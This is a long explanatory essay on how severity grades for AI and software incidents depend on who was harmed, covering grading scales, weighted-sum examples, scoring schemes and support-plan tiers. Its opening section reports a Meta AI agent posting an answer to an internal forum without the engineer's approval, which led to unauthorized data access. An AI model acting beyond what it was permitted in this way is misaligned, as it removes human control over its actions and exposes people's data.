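# How the severity grade of an AI failure depends on who was harmed

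## What a severity grade is and where the people harmed enter it

Organisations that run software grade failures by severity, meaning how bad people judge them to be, on a short scale from trivial to critical. The grade largely determines which staff drop their other work, how soon the fault gets fixed, whether anyone studies it afterwards and who hears about it. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence grade AI incidents the same way. These are events in which the use or failure of an AI system led to harm. The grade depends on what went wrong and how badly, but it can also depend on who was harmed: a paying customer or a free user, a user or a bystander, an adult or a child, someone in the company's home country or someone abroad.

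### An incident at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as answer questions, to analyse a colleague's technical query on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, an employee acted on it, and for almost two hours Meta staff could open company and user data they had no permission to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the incident was graded "SEV1", Meta's second-highest severity grade.

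The exposure went undiscovered for nearly two hours, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. Meta then closed the access, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* mentions a security review. The public learned of the incident from The Information, whose reporter had seen internal messages and an incident report. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it only then, adding that "no user data was mishandled". Disclosure through the press thus followed detection, grading, response and review.

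Meta was the deployer here, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The harmed party is whoever bears the harm, whether or not they use the system. In this case, the users whose records were exposed had no dealings with the agent. The Verge reported the SEV1 grade without the reasoning behind it, and exposing either company secrets or user records could have led to that grade.

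AI incident databases, which are public collections compiled mostly from news reports, try to record who was harmed and how. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs one. Its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) lists "consumers" and "business" as the affected stakeholders and classifies the harm under human or fundamental rights. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

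### Severity, priority and the grid

Software teams usually number severity in SEV levels, and on most scales SEV 1 is the worst. Meta's scale has a level above SEV 1. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) describes the scale Microsoft's engineers use, which runs from 0, the most severe, to 4. One company's SEV 1 is therefore not necessarily equivalent to another's.

Priority is the order in which an organisation deals with incidents, and it can differ from severity. *Understanding incident severity levels*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, gives two examples. A typo in a homepage headline breaks nothing, but the business may want it fixed at once because it looks bad. A crash that stops people from using an app is severe, but if it affects only 0.05% of users, other work may come first. Concern for the business's reputation raises the priority in the first example and the small number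 of affected users lowers it in the second, but neither changes the harm to each person.

Many IT departments set an incident's priority using a grid of impact and urgency. Impact is roughly how many people or how much of the business the failure affects, and urgency is how soon somebody needs a fix. The Government of Ontario (2019) publishes a full version in its incident management standard, with four levels each for impact and urgency. A failure that affects more than 1,000 users has the highest impact, one that affects more than 500 has the second-highest, and one that affects a single user has the third-highest. Urgency ranges from critical to low. Only an incident with the highest impact and critical urgency gets priority 1. Priority 2 requires an impact in the top two levels and at least high urgency. Everything else gets priority 3, except incidents with the lowest impact and lowest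 urgency, which get priority 4.

Ontario's impact list is almost entirely about users, offices and applications. The exception is "a failure affecting public safety", which has the highest impact however few users it affects. It is the only item under which harm to someone who never used the service can clearly raise the grade. The *Incident Management Guidelines* from Illinois's technology department, DoIT, define impact as the number of users affected. They also call priority "the main indicator of severity", so even official documents don't always keep priority and severity distinct.

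### One grade, many uses

Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that studies how software organisations handle incidents, lists several uses for a single severity grade. Engineers use it to call for help and to warn colleagues in support, legal or public relations without explaining the technicalities. Managers use it to set due dates for repairs, and sometimes to argue for a bigger hiring budget. Contracts may tie refunds to it. In some organisations, the grade also determines whether anyone reviews the incident.

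Whether outsiders are informed also depends on the severity grade. *Against Incident Severities and in Favor of Incident Types*, from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, describes a typical scale on which the top two levels lead to a formal investigation and public reports are expected. One level down, the investigation stays internal. Regulators apply their own legal tests rather than a company's severity grade, but that grade can determine whether the people who know those tests hear about the incident.

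A low severity grade can affect how soon an incident is resolved and whether anyone studies it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined several years of incidents at Microsoft and found that low-severity ones took the longest to resolve because teams left them open. The researchers then analyzed causes and fixes only for high-severity incidents. This was a reasonable way to reduce an enormous dataset, but it left the people affected by minor incidents out of the analysis. Adaptive Capacity Labs objects to the same habit inside companies. If only harm to customers triggers a review, it argues, staff come to assume that there is nothing to learn from incidents that didn't harm customers.

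### Why practitioners call the grade negotiable

People argue about the severity level because so much depends on it. Honeycomb describes an engineer who plays down a wide but easily fixed fault to avoid calling in half the company, and customer-facing staff who push the level up because they hear the complaints. Someone else may declare a high severity for a problem that has hurt nobody yet, just to get enough people working on it. The level is meant to describe the damage, but staff also use it to get the response they want. Adaptive Capacity Labs concludes that severity levels are "negotiable constructs" rather than objective measures, and Ruppe (2024) makes the same complaint in the title of a conference talk, *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?*

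Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) studied severity labels for ordinary software bugs, not AI failures. They looked at duplicate reports of the same fault in the open-source projects OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse, and found that about 51% of the duplicates had inconsistent severity labels. This is evidence of noise, which need not favour anyone. But pressure could influence grades this inconsistent, and some harmed parties can apply it through an account manager, a lawyer or a reporter, while others cannot.

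Honeycomb replaced numbered severity levels with descriptive types such as "ambiguous", "security" and "time bomb". Its "major" type covers incidents that hit key features or "important customers", so classification still depends partly on who was harmed.

### Four points where the harmed party can change the grade

Who was harmed can matter when someone notices the harm, when the organisation counts it, when it weights the count, and when a law or policy sets a threshold for reporting. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They tested a set of escalation criteria on ten AI incidents and found that the triggers depend on definitions, which depend on data that somebody holds. A gap early in the chain affects the later steps, because nobody can score a harm that has no category, and a harm without a score cannot cross a threshold.

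A company has to notice a failure before it can grade it, and it is more likely to notice when the people harmed can contact it. Automatic monitors check the operator's own machines for errors and delays, but they miss many incidents in AI services. Chen and colleagues report that people (engineers and customers) rather than monitors raised 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. A person whom a chatbot defames, or whose face ends up in a fake image, may have no account with the company and no access to its customer support. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some diffuse harms come to light only if the people affected report them, perhaps to the police or the press.

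Severity rules differ in what they count, which may be requests, accounts, revenue, people, deaths or money lost. Illinois counts users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, uses a five-level scale with a different unit for each kind of harm. Its middle level covers 1 to 99 casualties, a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. A count of casualties can include anyone, but a count of users leaves out everyone else who was harmed, and a count of dollars is highest where people had the most money to lose. Report forms also differ in whom they cover. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template focuses on users, while the OECD's has room for children, trade unions and businesses.

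Some harms don't fit any unit well. Two of the cases Gomez and colleagues tested were sexual or otherwise non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Regulators had treated both as severe, but each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories and did not reach 4 in any, and the scale could not add scores across categories.

A weight is a number that sets how heavily harm to one group counts under a rule, relative to the same harm to another group. Few rules include this number. More often, an exception implies the weighting, such as a separate line for executives. Gomez and colleagues treat scoring as part of the definitions, but weighting deserves separate attention because an organisation can notice and count everyone harmed and still rank some people's losses above others'.

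The reporting threshold is the level of harm above which a law or policy requires a report, and its wording also determines who counts. Under the EU's AI Act, the death of "a person" can make an incident serious, whoever the person was. According to Gomez and colleagues' summary, one test in the EU's rules for financial firms is whether an incident affected more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. That test doesn't count someone waiting for a payment from one of those clients.

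### Greater harm and greater weight

Suppose a chatbot recommends a starvation diet to a forty-year-old and to a twelve-year-old girl. The output is the same, but the girl is probably less able to recognise the advice as bad, and the diet can do her body more harm. An organisation that gives her case a higher grade is applying the same standard to both people and recording the greater harm to her. It needs information about the victim to do this, so it makes sense that one of the classification schemes in the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, has a field for whether a minor was involved.

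Greater weight is different because the rule ranks an equal injury higher depending on who suffered it. CERN's *Incident Management*, a 2017 page from the European physics laboratory, gives a clear example. The laboratory computes priority as urgency plus impact minus one, where 1 is the most pressing. An incident of urgency 2 and impact 3 therefore has priority 4. If the person affected is a VIP, staff raise the same fault one step, to priority 3.

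How much a VIP exception matters depends on where it enters the grading rule. Illinois puts an incident that affects one executive or VIP at the same impact level as the failure of a whole agency. Ontario instead lists VIP interruptions under critical urgency, which has a real effect only when the impact is already large. It makes little difference to a VIP with a problem of their own, because an incident affecting one user is priority 3 at both medium and critical urgency.

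An executive without email sometimes holds up many other people, and a defender of such rules could cite this. But the impact score could record that greater harm directly, and CERN's extra step applies whether or not anyone else is waiting.

Research also blurs the difference between greater harm and greater weight. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for assessing AI risk, assigns a severity value to each group of stakeholders and ranks the groups by it. The value is meant to express how badly AI systems can harm that group. But because it is assigned to the group rather than to the event, a mild injury to a high-ranked group carries the same value as a grave injury to that group, and in practice the value works as a weight.

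Payment, nationality and publicity do not in themselves make an injury worse, but each can coincide with something that does. A customer on an expensive contract may be a hospital, and a victim abroad may have no regulator to turn to, which would be a reason to grade the injury higher, not lower. A gap in average grades between two groups is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone has compared similar injuries. A company may also have defensible reasons to treat equal injuries differently. It might decide to protect children more strictly, or to honour a support contract that a customer has paid for. Those are choices about whom to serve first, and they need their own justification.

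### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what a rule implies for different victims, but this does not show that anyone follows the rule. Written scales, contracts and statutes show what an organisation has committed to count, but not which grade an engineer chose during an incident. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of identity, because researchers can describe the same injury twice and change only the victim. But the cases are invented, and the people grading them have often never run an incident.

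Records of deployed systems contain real grades and delays, but incidents differ in many ways at once, and companies restrict publication of the figures. Microsoft's policy, for example, required Chen and colleagues to publish normalised numbers.

Incident databases are open and large, but they are further from the event. The dataset behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) covers 1,498 incidents, with fields for the "alleged" deployer, developer and harmed parties. Its severity scoring is partly inferred from descriptions of the incidents. The AI Incident Database rates severity in ten categories of harm but makes no claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another, so its ratings can't be used to tell whether someone whose privacy was violated fared better than someone who was injured. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident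 Monitoring* warns that raw incident counts mix people's willingness to report, how widely people use a system and how often harm actually occurs.

Corporate filings show what managers thought investors needed to know. If a filing mentions no incident, there may have been none, or the incident may have harmed people whose injuries cost the company little. Case reports can follow the decisions in order, as with Meta, but journalists choose striking cases, and a single case provides nothing to compare it with. Nobody can observe what grade Meta would have given the same two-hour exposure if the data had belonged only to the company.

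## How the choice of what to count changes the grade

Real incidents differ in too many ways at once to show what a grading rule does by itself. Invented ones avoid that problem, because the harm can stay the same while the rule changes. The easiest way to compare rules is to write severity as a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢhᵢ

S is the severity of the failure, and i stands for each affected person in turn. The harm score hᵢ is how badly the failure hurt that person, and the weight wᵢ is how heavily that harm counts. Σ means adding up the products wᵢhᵢ for everyone on the list. If every weight is 1, S is the total harm.

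Choosing who goes on the list matters as much as choosing the weights. A person left off the list adds nothing to S, just as if their weight were zero. A company that counts only its users therefore gives bystanders a weight of zero, even if nobody there decided to.

Several familiar rules are versions of this sum in which the harm score is always 1. If every weight is also 1, S is the number of people affected. If each weight is what the person's account pays, S is revenue at risk. If each weight is the number of failed requests the person sent, S is the total number of failed requests. If each weight is one divided by the size of the person's group, S is the share of the group affected, so members of small groups count for more. Grading by the worst single harm is different because it doesn't add harms together.

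### Three invented failures

Suppose an imaginary AI company has three failures on the same morning.

Failure A delays the work of 80,000 people employed by business customers. Those customers bring in 30% of the company's revenue, and the failure affects 8% of all requests. But the 80,000 are only 2% of the people who use the product through an employer. Each delay has a harm score of 1.

Failure B gives wrong advice to 12,000 free users who write in a minority language. They send only 0.3% of requests, but they are 90% of the people who use the product in that language. Each of them has a harm score of 10.

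Failure C wrongly stops the welfare benefits of 60 people whom a public office screened with the company's model. These people never used the model. None of the company's revenue depends on them, the fault involves almost no requests, and they are 4% of the people screened. Each person's harm score is 3,000.

| What the rule measures | A: delayed staff | B: wrong advice | C: stopped benefits | Comes first |
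|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 80,000 | 12,000 | 60 | A |
| Revenue at risk | 30% | 0 | 0 | A |
| Requests affected | 8% | 0.3% | almost 0 | A |
| Share of the group affected | 2% | 90% | 4% | B |
| Worst single harm | 1 | 10 | 3,000 | C |
| Total harm, equal weights | 80,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 | C |

A has by far the largest totals for people, revenue and requests. An engineer watching only a chart of failed requests might not notice C.

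B ranks first only when failures are graded by the share of the group harmed. That share shows that the product has more or less stopped giving usable advice in one language, which the figure of 0.3% of requests would hide. But the share depends on which group somebody chooses as the denominator. If the company has 20 million free users and compares the 12,000 with all of them, the share drops from 90% to 0.06%. The rule also gives odd results for tiny groups, since a fault that hits both members of a group of two scores 100% and outranks all three failures.

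C comes first under the last two rules, which have opposite weaknesses. Grading by the worst single harm ignores how many people were harmed, so a failure that harmed one person with a score of 11 would rank above B, which harmed 12,000. Grading by the sum lets enough small harms outweigh any grave one. If A had delayed 180,001 people, it would have ranked above C, even though each of them lost only a little time.

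### How much depends on the harm scores

The sum is the only rule in the table that depends on how many delays are as bad as one stopped benefit. Grading by the worst harm uses only the order of the scores, and the other rules don't use the scores at all. So the scores should be tested before anyone relies on C's first place.

The standard way to do this in *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, is to calculate a "switching value", which is how far an assumption must move before the preferred option stops being the best. For C to lose first place to B, C's harm score has to fall from 3,000 to 2,000, a drop of a third, or B's has to rise from 10 to 15. For C to lose first place to A, A's score has to rise from 1 to 2.25.

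These numbers are easier to judge when converted to hours. If each delay in A takes up half an hour of someone's working time, a score of 2,000 corresponds to 1,000 hours, or 25 forty-hour weeks. C should therefore rank first only if wrongly losing benefits is worse than losing 25 weeks of working time. That seems plausible for a family that can't pay its rent, but much less plausible for a claimant whose payments resumed after three days.

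Smaller disagreements can add up to the same reversal. Lowering C's score by 20% and raising B's by 25% changes the totals to 144,000 for C and 150,000 for B. Differences of that size would not be surprising. *AI Harmonics* cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings because information is incomplete. C's lead is much more secure under the worst-harm rule, where its score would have to be 300 times too high for B to tie.

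The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illness and death across countries, faced a similar problem with its scores. It gives each health condition a "disability weight" from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Despite its name, the weight is a harm score in the terms used here, because it describes the condition and not the person. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, using expert judgement to set these weights was controversial, and the 2010 edition instead used data from thousands of respondents in different countries. A company could survey people about AI harms the same way, if it also asked people who don't use its products.

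### Why a money threshold favours the rich

A rule that counts money gives more weight to people who owned more expensive things. Money still looks like a neutral unit because it puts different kinds of losses on one scale.

Suppose an incident counts as catastrophic once it destroys $1 billion of property, a kind of threshold that some AI laws use. If homes are worth $500,000 each, the incident must destroy 2,000 of them to reach the threshold. If they are worth $10,000 each, it must destroy 100,000. Each destroyed home is a family's loss in both places, but the poorer place must lose 50 times as many homes before the incident counts as catastrophic.

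The effect is the same lower down the scale. The middle level of the expert survey described earlier begins at $1 million. It takes only two of the expensive homes to reach that level, but 100 of the cheap ones.

Money thresholds have a practical advantage because damage in dollars is relatively easy to estimate and audit, while a harm score needs a judgement that people can dispute. Rebuilding an expensive house also takes more labour and materials, which the larger dollar figure reflects. But that figure measures replacement cost, so someone who wants to know how many families lost their homes would do better to count homes.

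### Equal weights

The simplest choice of weights is to set them all to 1. The Global Burden of Disease study comes close to this. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. According to *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, the calculation leaves out race, socioeconomic status and occupation, and everyone in the same state of health gets the same disability weight.

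The argument for weighting all victims equally is that an equal injury is an equal loss, whoever suffers it. Equal weights also leave less to negotiate. Staff can still argue about how bad an injury was, but nobody can raise the grade by pointing out that the victim is important.

The best objection to equal weights is that they are only as fair as the harm scores. If a grader pictures a typical victim and gives everyone the same score, that score will be too low for people without savings or a second source of advice. A defender of equal weights can reply that the grader should correct the scores and leave the weights alone, which in the example would mean giving a higher score to claimants who had nothing else to live on. This reply doesn't satisfy people who think an equal loss matters more when it falls on someone whose life is already going badly.

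Early versions of the same study used age weights, which made a year of life in young adulthood count for more than a year in infancy or old age. IHME reports that these weights were dropped after criticism and consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. Each year now counts the same, but age still affects the result because a child who dies usually loses more years than a pensioner who dies.

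### Extra weight for the worse off

Two arguments support giving more weight to people who are worse off. The first is that losing £1,000 hurts a poor household more than a rich one. The second is a moral view that philosophers call prioritarianism, which holds that even when two people lose the same amount of wellbeing, the loss to the worse-off person matters more.

The UK government uses the argument about money. Its formula for a group's welfare weight is:

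weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. A group with half the national median income then has a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the median about 0.41. A £1,000 loss counts as roughly £2,460 for the first group and £410 for the second. Analysts who use the weights must show the unweighted result next to the weighted one, so ministers can see what the weighting changed.

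The exponent, 1.3, sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises, and it comes from a review of international evidence. Other choices are defensible. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting (valuing future costs and benefits less than present ones) assumes 1.0 for a closely related quantity and lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. These exponents give fairly similar weights of 2, 2.46 and 2.83 for a group with half the median income, but 10, 20 and 32 for a group with a tenth of it, so the weights differ most for the poorest people.

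The example of the destroyed homes shows how much the exponent can matter. Suppose incomes in the two places differ by the same factor of 50 as house prices, and the weight in the richer place is 1. With an exponent of 1, the weights exactly cancel the price difference, so 2,000 destroyed homes reach the threshold in either place. With an exponent of 1.3, about 620 homes are enough in the poorer place, compared with 100,000 there without weights.

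These weights correct for measuring harm in money, so they don't automatically belong in a sum that measures harm some other way. Suppose the 60 claimants in C have half the median income. If their score of 3,000 already reflects what losing benefits does to a poor household, multiplying it by 2.46 counts their poverty twice. The Green Book makes a similar distinction between money and health when it discounts future health benefits at a lower rate than most other benefits, on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise.

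The Green Book also defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. Its method can give a poor household in Britain two or three times the usual weight while not counting a poorer household abroad at all. A company that copied the formula would have to decide separately whom to count.

The United States briefly had a similar option. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget rewrote Circular A-4, the guidance that federal agencies follow when they analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The new version allowed agencies to use weights based on income. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. According to the White House list of memoranda, the office rescinded it on 12 February 2025. This brought back the 2003 version and removed the income weights from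 the guidance.

The dispute over the American weights was partly practical. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, examine the modelling and data problems that such weights raise. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies can use weights, and that doing so can overcome bias against people on lower incomes. As the homes show, unweighted dollars are not neutral, but an agency can't weight a cost properly if it can't find out who bears it.

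This is also the best objection to using such weights for AI incidents. An engineer on call rarely knows the income of the people affected and has only minutes to choose a grade. Broad labels such as "vulnerable" are easier to apply, and some AI schemes use them. *AIRA-F*, a framework for scoring AI risks posted on the forum LessWrong, gives extra weight to risks that affect vulnerable populations, along with risks to physical safety and mental health. But the definition of vulnerable groups in AI Harmonics includes women, children, disabled people, and ethnic and religious minorities. Women and children alone make up most of the world's population, so extra weight for everyone in these groups would do little to single out the people most in need.

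### Extra weight for people with a contract

A company might instead give more weight to people it has a contractual duty to. The argument is that a promise creates a new obligation. Business customers paid for reliable service, and may have given up other suppliers or backup systems because they expected it. If the company treats them like everyone else when something breaks, its promise has given them no extra protection.

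In the example, any weight above 2.25 on the staff of business customers makes A the most severe failure. At a weight of 3, A's severity is 240,000, compared with 180,000 for C and 120,000 for B.

The objection is that a contract binds only the parties who signed it. The 60 claimants never agreed that their loss should count for less than an office worker's delay, and they had no chance to buy a higher weight. A contract can justify sending engineers to the paying customer by an agreed deadline, but that is a matter of priority rather than severity. If a company includes the contract in the severity grade, it cannot separate the two later, when it uses the same grade to decide which failures to study or disclose.

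Duties don't come only from contracts. The public office in C probably has a statutory duty to decide its claimants' cases lawfully, and the company may also have a duty to people its product could foreseeably harm. If duties affect the weights, there is no obvious reason to count only contractual ones.

### AI Harmonics: a score built from the order of the victims

The weighted sum needs numerical harm scores. AI Harmonics notes that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse, so it uses an ordinal measure, which depends only on rank order. The measure ranks kinds of harm, such as physical or financial harm, rather than single incidents.

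The data are 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies. They record which groups each incident harmed and how. The calculation then works as follows:

1. Put the nine groups in order from least to most severe. The paper's order, which it labels illustrative, is artists and content creators, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public.
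2. For one kind of harm, work out what share of the annotations falls on each group.
3. Draw a curve from left to right. For each group in turn, move right by its share and up by one ninth.
4. Measure the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1. This is the score.
5. Repeat for the other kinds of harm, and give the highest scores the most urgent attention.

The area has a simple meaning. Each group's slice is as wide as its share, and its average height is its rank minus one half, divided by nine. Added together, the slices give:

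score = (average rank of the harmed groups − ½) ÷ 9

The measure weights incidents only by who was harmed, and ignores how grave each injury was and how many people were hurt. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, an average rank of about 8.2, which falls between government and the general public. Physical harm scores 0.73, an average rank of about 7.1.

The scores therefore depend heavily on the illustrative order. The researchers calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order could produce. For political and economic harm, these were 0.13 and 0.86, and the published score is almost the maximum. Financial and business harm came last in the original ranking with 0.51, but it scores at least 0.35 in every order. It therefore ranks above political and economic harm in the order that gives the latter 0.13.

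AI Harmonics nevertheless describes its rankings as stable. The researchers swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, and the resulting rankings of harms had correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means identical. But nine groups form 36 pairs, and five swaps between neighbours can reverse at most five of them. The test shows that small disagreements about the order don't matter much, but it provides little evidence about larger ones, such as whether to put the general public or workers first.

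If each of the three invented failures is treated as its own kind of harm, the illustrative order puts C last, even though C has the greatest total harm. The claimants in C fit the definition of "subjects", people whom a system targets and who have little or no control over it. Subjects rank second from the bottom, so C scores 0.17. The staff in A are users, so A scores 0.61. The speakers of a minority language in B could count as a vulnerable group, which would give B a score of 0.72.

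If an annotator labelled the claimants "vulnerable" because many were disabled, C would tie with B. Annotators hardly ever used the label "subjects" in the actual data, so they may often make the same choice. Bystanders and subjects are ranked very differently, although neither need have used the system. Passers-by and local communities count as the general public, which has the highest rank.

### Singh's score: the larger of two multipliers

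A scheme for AI security incidents takes almost the opposite approach. Singh, in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*, published the method to stop anyone from patenting it. In outline, the score is:

score = (H + O + X) × max(P, R) × q

H is the weight of the most serious kind of harm present. O is half the combined weight of the other kinds, up to a fixed cap, so that many minor harms can't equal one severe harm. X adds points for the circumstances of the attack. The largest of these counts most, each further one contributes half as much as the one before, and the total is capped.

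The sum is then multiplied by P, which reflects the number of people affected, or R, which reflects the "blast radius" (roughly, how far the damage spreads), whichever is larger. Finally, q reflects how good the evidence is and how far the investigation has got, and it can lower the score but never raise it. The result places the incident in one of five severity levels and helps decide whether it must go to a regulator. A human has to review that decision when confidence is low.

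Using only the larger multiplier, rather than both, can change how failures rank. In an invented example, failures A, B and C have harm totals of 2, 5 and 9. A affects many people and spreads widely, so its P is 2 and its R is 2.5. B has a P of 1.5 and an R of 1, and C has a P and an R of 1. With the larger multiplier, A scores 5, B scores 7.5 and C scores 9. Multiplying by both P and R would raise A's score to 10 and move it from last place to first. Failures that reach many people often spread through many systems too, so multiplying by both would often count the same breadth twice.

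The scheme doesn't take the identity of the harmed party as an input, so it has no explicit weight for one group over another. The points for circumstances don't add one either, because all the circumstances Singh lists in a companion disclosure are types of attack, such as tampering with training data or overriding a model's instructions through a prompt. A failure without an attacker, like any of the three here, would get none of these points.

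The evidence factor could still disadvantage some victims. A business customer can usually supply logs, timestamps and a technical contact, while someone whose benefits stopped may not even know that an AI system was involved. If weak evidence halves C's score from 9 to 4.5, C drops to last place even though the 60 people's losses are the same.

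## What company severity scales and support contracts say

Written severity scales express their weights in ordinary phrases such as "all customers" or "your business", rather than in numbers as a formula does. To find the weights, a reader has to ask whose problems would count under each phrase.

The impact scale from Illinois DoIT has four levels, based mainly on how many users are affected. The lowest covers one user, the next covers two or more users but "less than one entire agency", and level 2 covers the failure of one whole agency. Level 2 also covers anything that "Impacts an executive or VIP", regardless of how many users are affected. An executive's broken laptop is therefore rated as higher impact than a fault that stops 900 people in an agency of 1,000. Illinois doesn't explain this criterion or define "VIP".

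Impact and urgency automatically determine priority, which sets the resolution time and the order of work. The questions that go with the scale, such as whether the fault affects "other people at your location", are written for callers who work for the state. It is unclear whether a resident whose benefit payment fails because of the same fault counts as a user. Her case is most likely to get a higher grade through the top urgency level, which covers incidents with "regulatory, security, or reputational impact".

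### What company handbooks count

In one guide, Atlassian first calls severity levels "a measurement of the impact an incident has on the business" and later measures severity by the effect on users. Its examples are mostly based on how many customers are affected. An outage of a customer-facing service is a SEV 1 if it affects all customers and a SEV 2 if it affects a subset. Both levels alert on-call staff at any hour, while a SEV 3, a minor inconvenience, can wait for the working day. The grade doesn't depend on the size of the subset or on what those customers were using the service for.

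Two of Atlassian's other SEV 1 examples, the loss of customer data and "Confidentiality or privacy is breached", depend on the type of harm. The second does not specify a victim, so it could cover a stranger whose details a customer had stored.

The guide also raises the question of whether an app that serves a single time zone should give a failure at 3 a.m. the same level as one at peak hours. A lower level seems fair for a local business, because few people are awake to notice. But a company with customers on several continents might apply the same rule using head office time, and so lower the level of failures that hit customers abroad during their working day.

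GitLab makes tools for software developers. The *Incident Management* page of its public staff handbook sets out two severity tests, and meeting either one is enough. Under the first, an incident reaches the top level if it affects users so badly that "their customers or business outputs will be impacted", and the second level if it disrupts the users' internal operations. Harm that passes through a customer to other people therefore ranks above harm that stops at the customer. This is unusual because harm to people with no GitLab account can raise the grade, though only if it comes through a customer's business. A hospital could argue that treating patients is its "business output", but a passer-by has no such link to a customer.

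The second test is damage to GitLab itself, which can count even if no users are harmed. GitLab's examples include "high press attention", which can put a serious security flaw on the second severity level. There is a decent reason for this, since press coverage can alert attackers to a flaw. But two equally dangerous flaws can get different grades because a journalist wrote about only one of them.

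GitLab automatically pages an engineer for level 1 and 2 incidents and requires a review afterwards. Level 3 and 4 incidents can wait until Monday, and staff can close them without a review. During a very large outage, GitLab may also hold live calls with "key customers". If level 3 or 4 incidents keep recurring and need weekend work, staff combine them into one level 2 incident, regardless of how many people were harmed.

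Other GitLab teams count differently:

- The team that runs the customer support systems grades by how critical the system is and how badly it has failed. If several things break, the worst one sets the grade, "regardless of scope or quantity of items in lower levels", according to GitLab's *Incidents*. This is the worst-single-harm rule.
- The marketing website team looks "beyond the number of affected individuals" to the effect on "various categories of our key stakeholders", in the words of GitLab's *Incident Response Matrix*.
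- For software bugs, GitLab's *Align infradev severity matrix definition to include Dedicated* notes that one product, Dedicated, had different thresholds from the main GitLab.com service. It proposes using the percentage of users affected, which gives each user of a small product more weight.

*Severity Levels*, from the alerting software company PagerDuty, classifies a partial loss of functionality "not affecting majority of customers" as a SEV-3, just below the level at which the company starts its major incident response. By that wording, 49% of customers could lose a feature without triggering that response. But PagerDuty also treats any event as major if an employee thinks it needs the full response, so a failure that affects a small group can still qualify if an employee knows about the group.

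### Which severity levels a support plan allows

Support contracts have their own severity scales, separate from the grades providers give their outages. The customer chooses the level when asking for help, and that level sets how soon an engineer must reply, and so whose problem gets attention first.

Amazon, which runs the AWS cloud, and Microsoft, which runs Azure, publish what each support plan includes. Prices are monthly, and the AWS prices are minimums.

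| Plan | Highest level a customer can choose | Target for first response at that level |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Basic (free) | No technical cases | None |
| AWS Business Support+ ($29) | Business/mission-critical system down | 30 minutes |
| AWS Enterprise Support ($5,000) | Business/mission-critical system down | 15 minutes |
| AWS Unified Operations ($50,000) | Business/mission-critical system down | 5 minutes |
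| Azure Developer ($29) | C, minimal business impact | 8 business hours |
| Azure Standard | A, critical business impact | 1 hour |
| Azure ProDirect ($1,000) | A, critical business impact | 1 hour |

At AWS, any paying customer on a current support plan can now use the highest severity level. The more expensive plans offer a faster reply at that level. The response targets for the four lower levels, which range from one hour to 24 hours, are the same on all three plans.

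This change is recent. Under the older rules in AWS's *Legacy experience*, a support manual, only the Enterprise plans included "Business-critical system down". However bad the failure was, the highest level available was one level lower for Business customers and three levels lower for Developer customers. AWS lets existing subscribers keep several of the older plans until 1 January 2027. The older division also remains on the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, where Business Support stops at "Production system down", and in AWS China's table, where only Enterprise customers get the top level.

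Azure still caps the severity level by plan. The maximum on Microsoft's Developer plan is C, which stands for "Minimal business impact". If the same fault takes two companies offline, the one on the Standard plan can report critical impact, but the one on the Developer plan has to report minimal impact, even though the label is supposed to describe the damage. A record of cases sorted by severity would show the Developer customer's outage as trivial, and anyone who used that record to decide which faults to study would also underrate it.

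A customer who chooses severity A must also work with Microsoft's engineers around the clock until they solve the problem, or Microsoft may lower the case to B. This condition is reasonable because the engineers need someone to answer their questions, but it is harder for small organizations to meet. A firm with three shifts of technicians can keep its A overnight, while a charity with one technician may not be able to. Microsoft bases its targets on round-the-clock support in English for severities A and B, and in Japanese for A. Customers who need German or Korean get help in that language during local business hours.

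According to AWS's manual, Enterprise customers can change the severity of a case themselves if the problem gets worse, while other customers have to ask a support agent.

### For and against customer tiers

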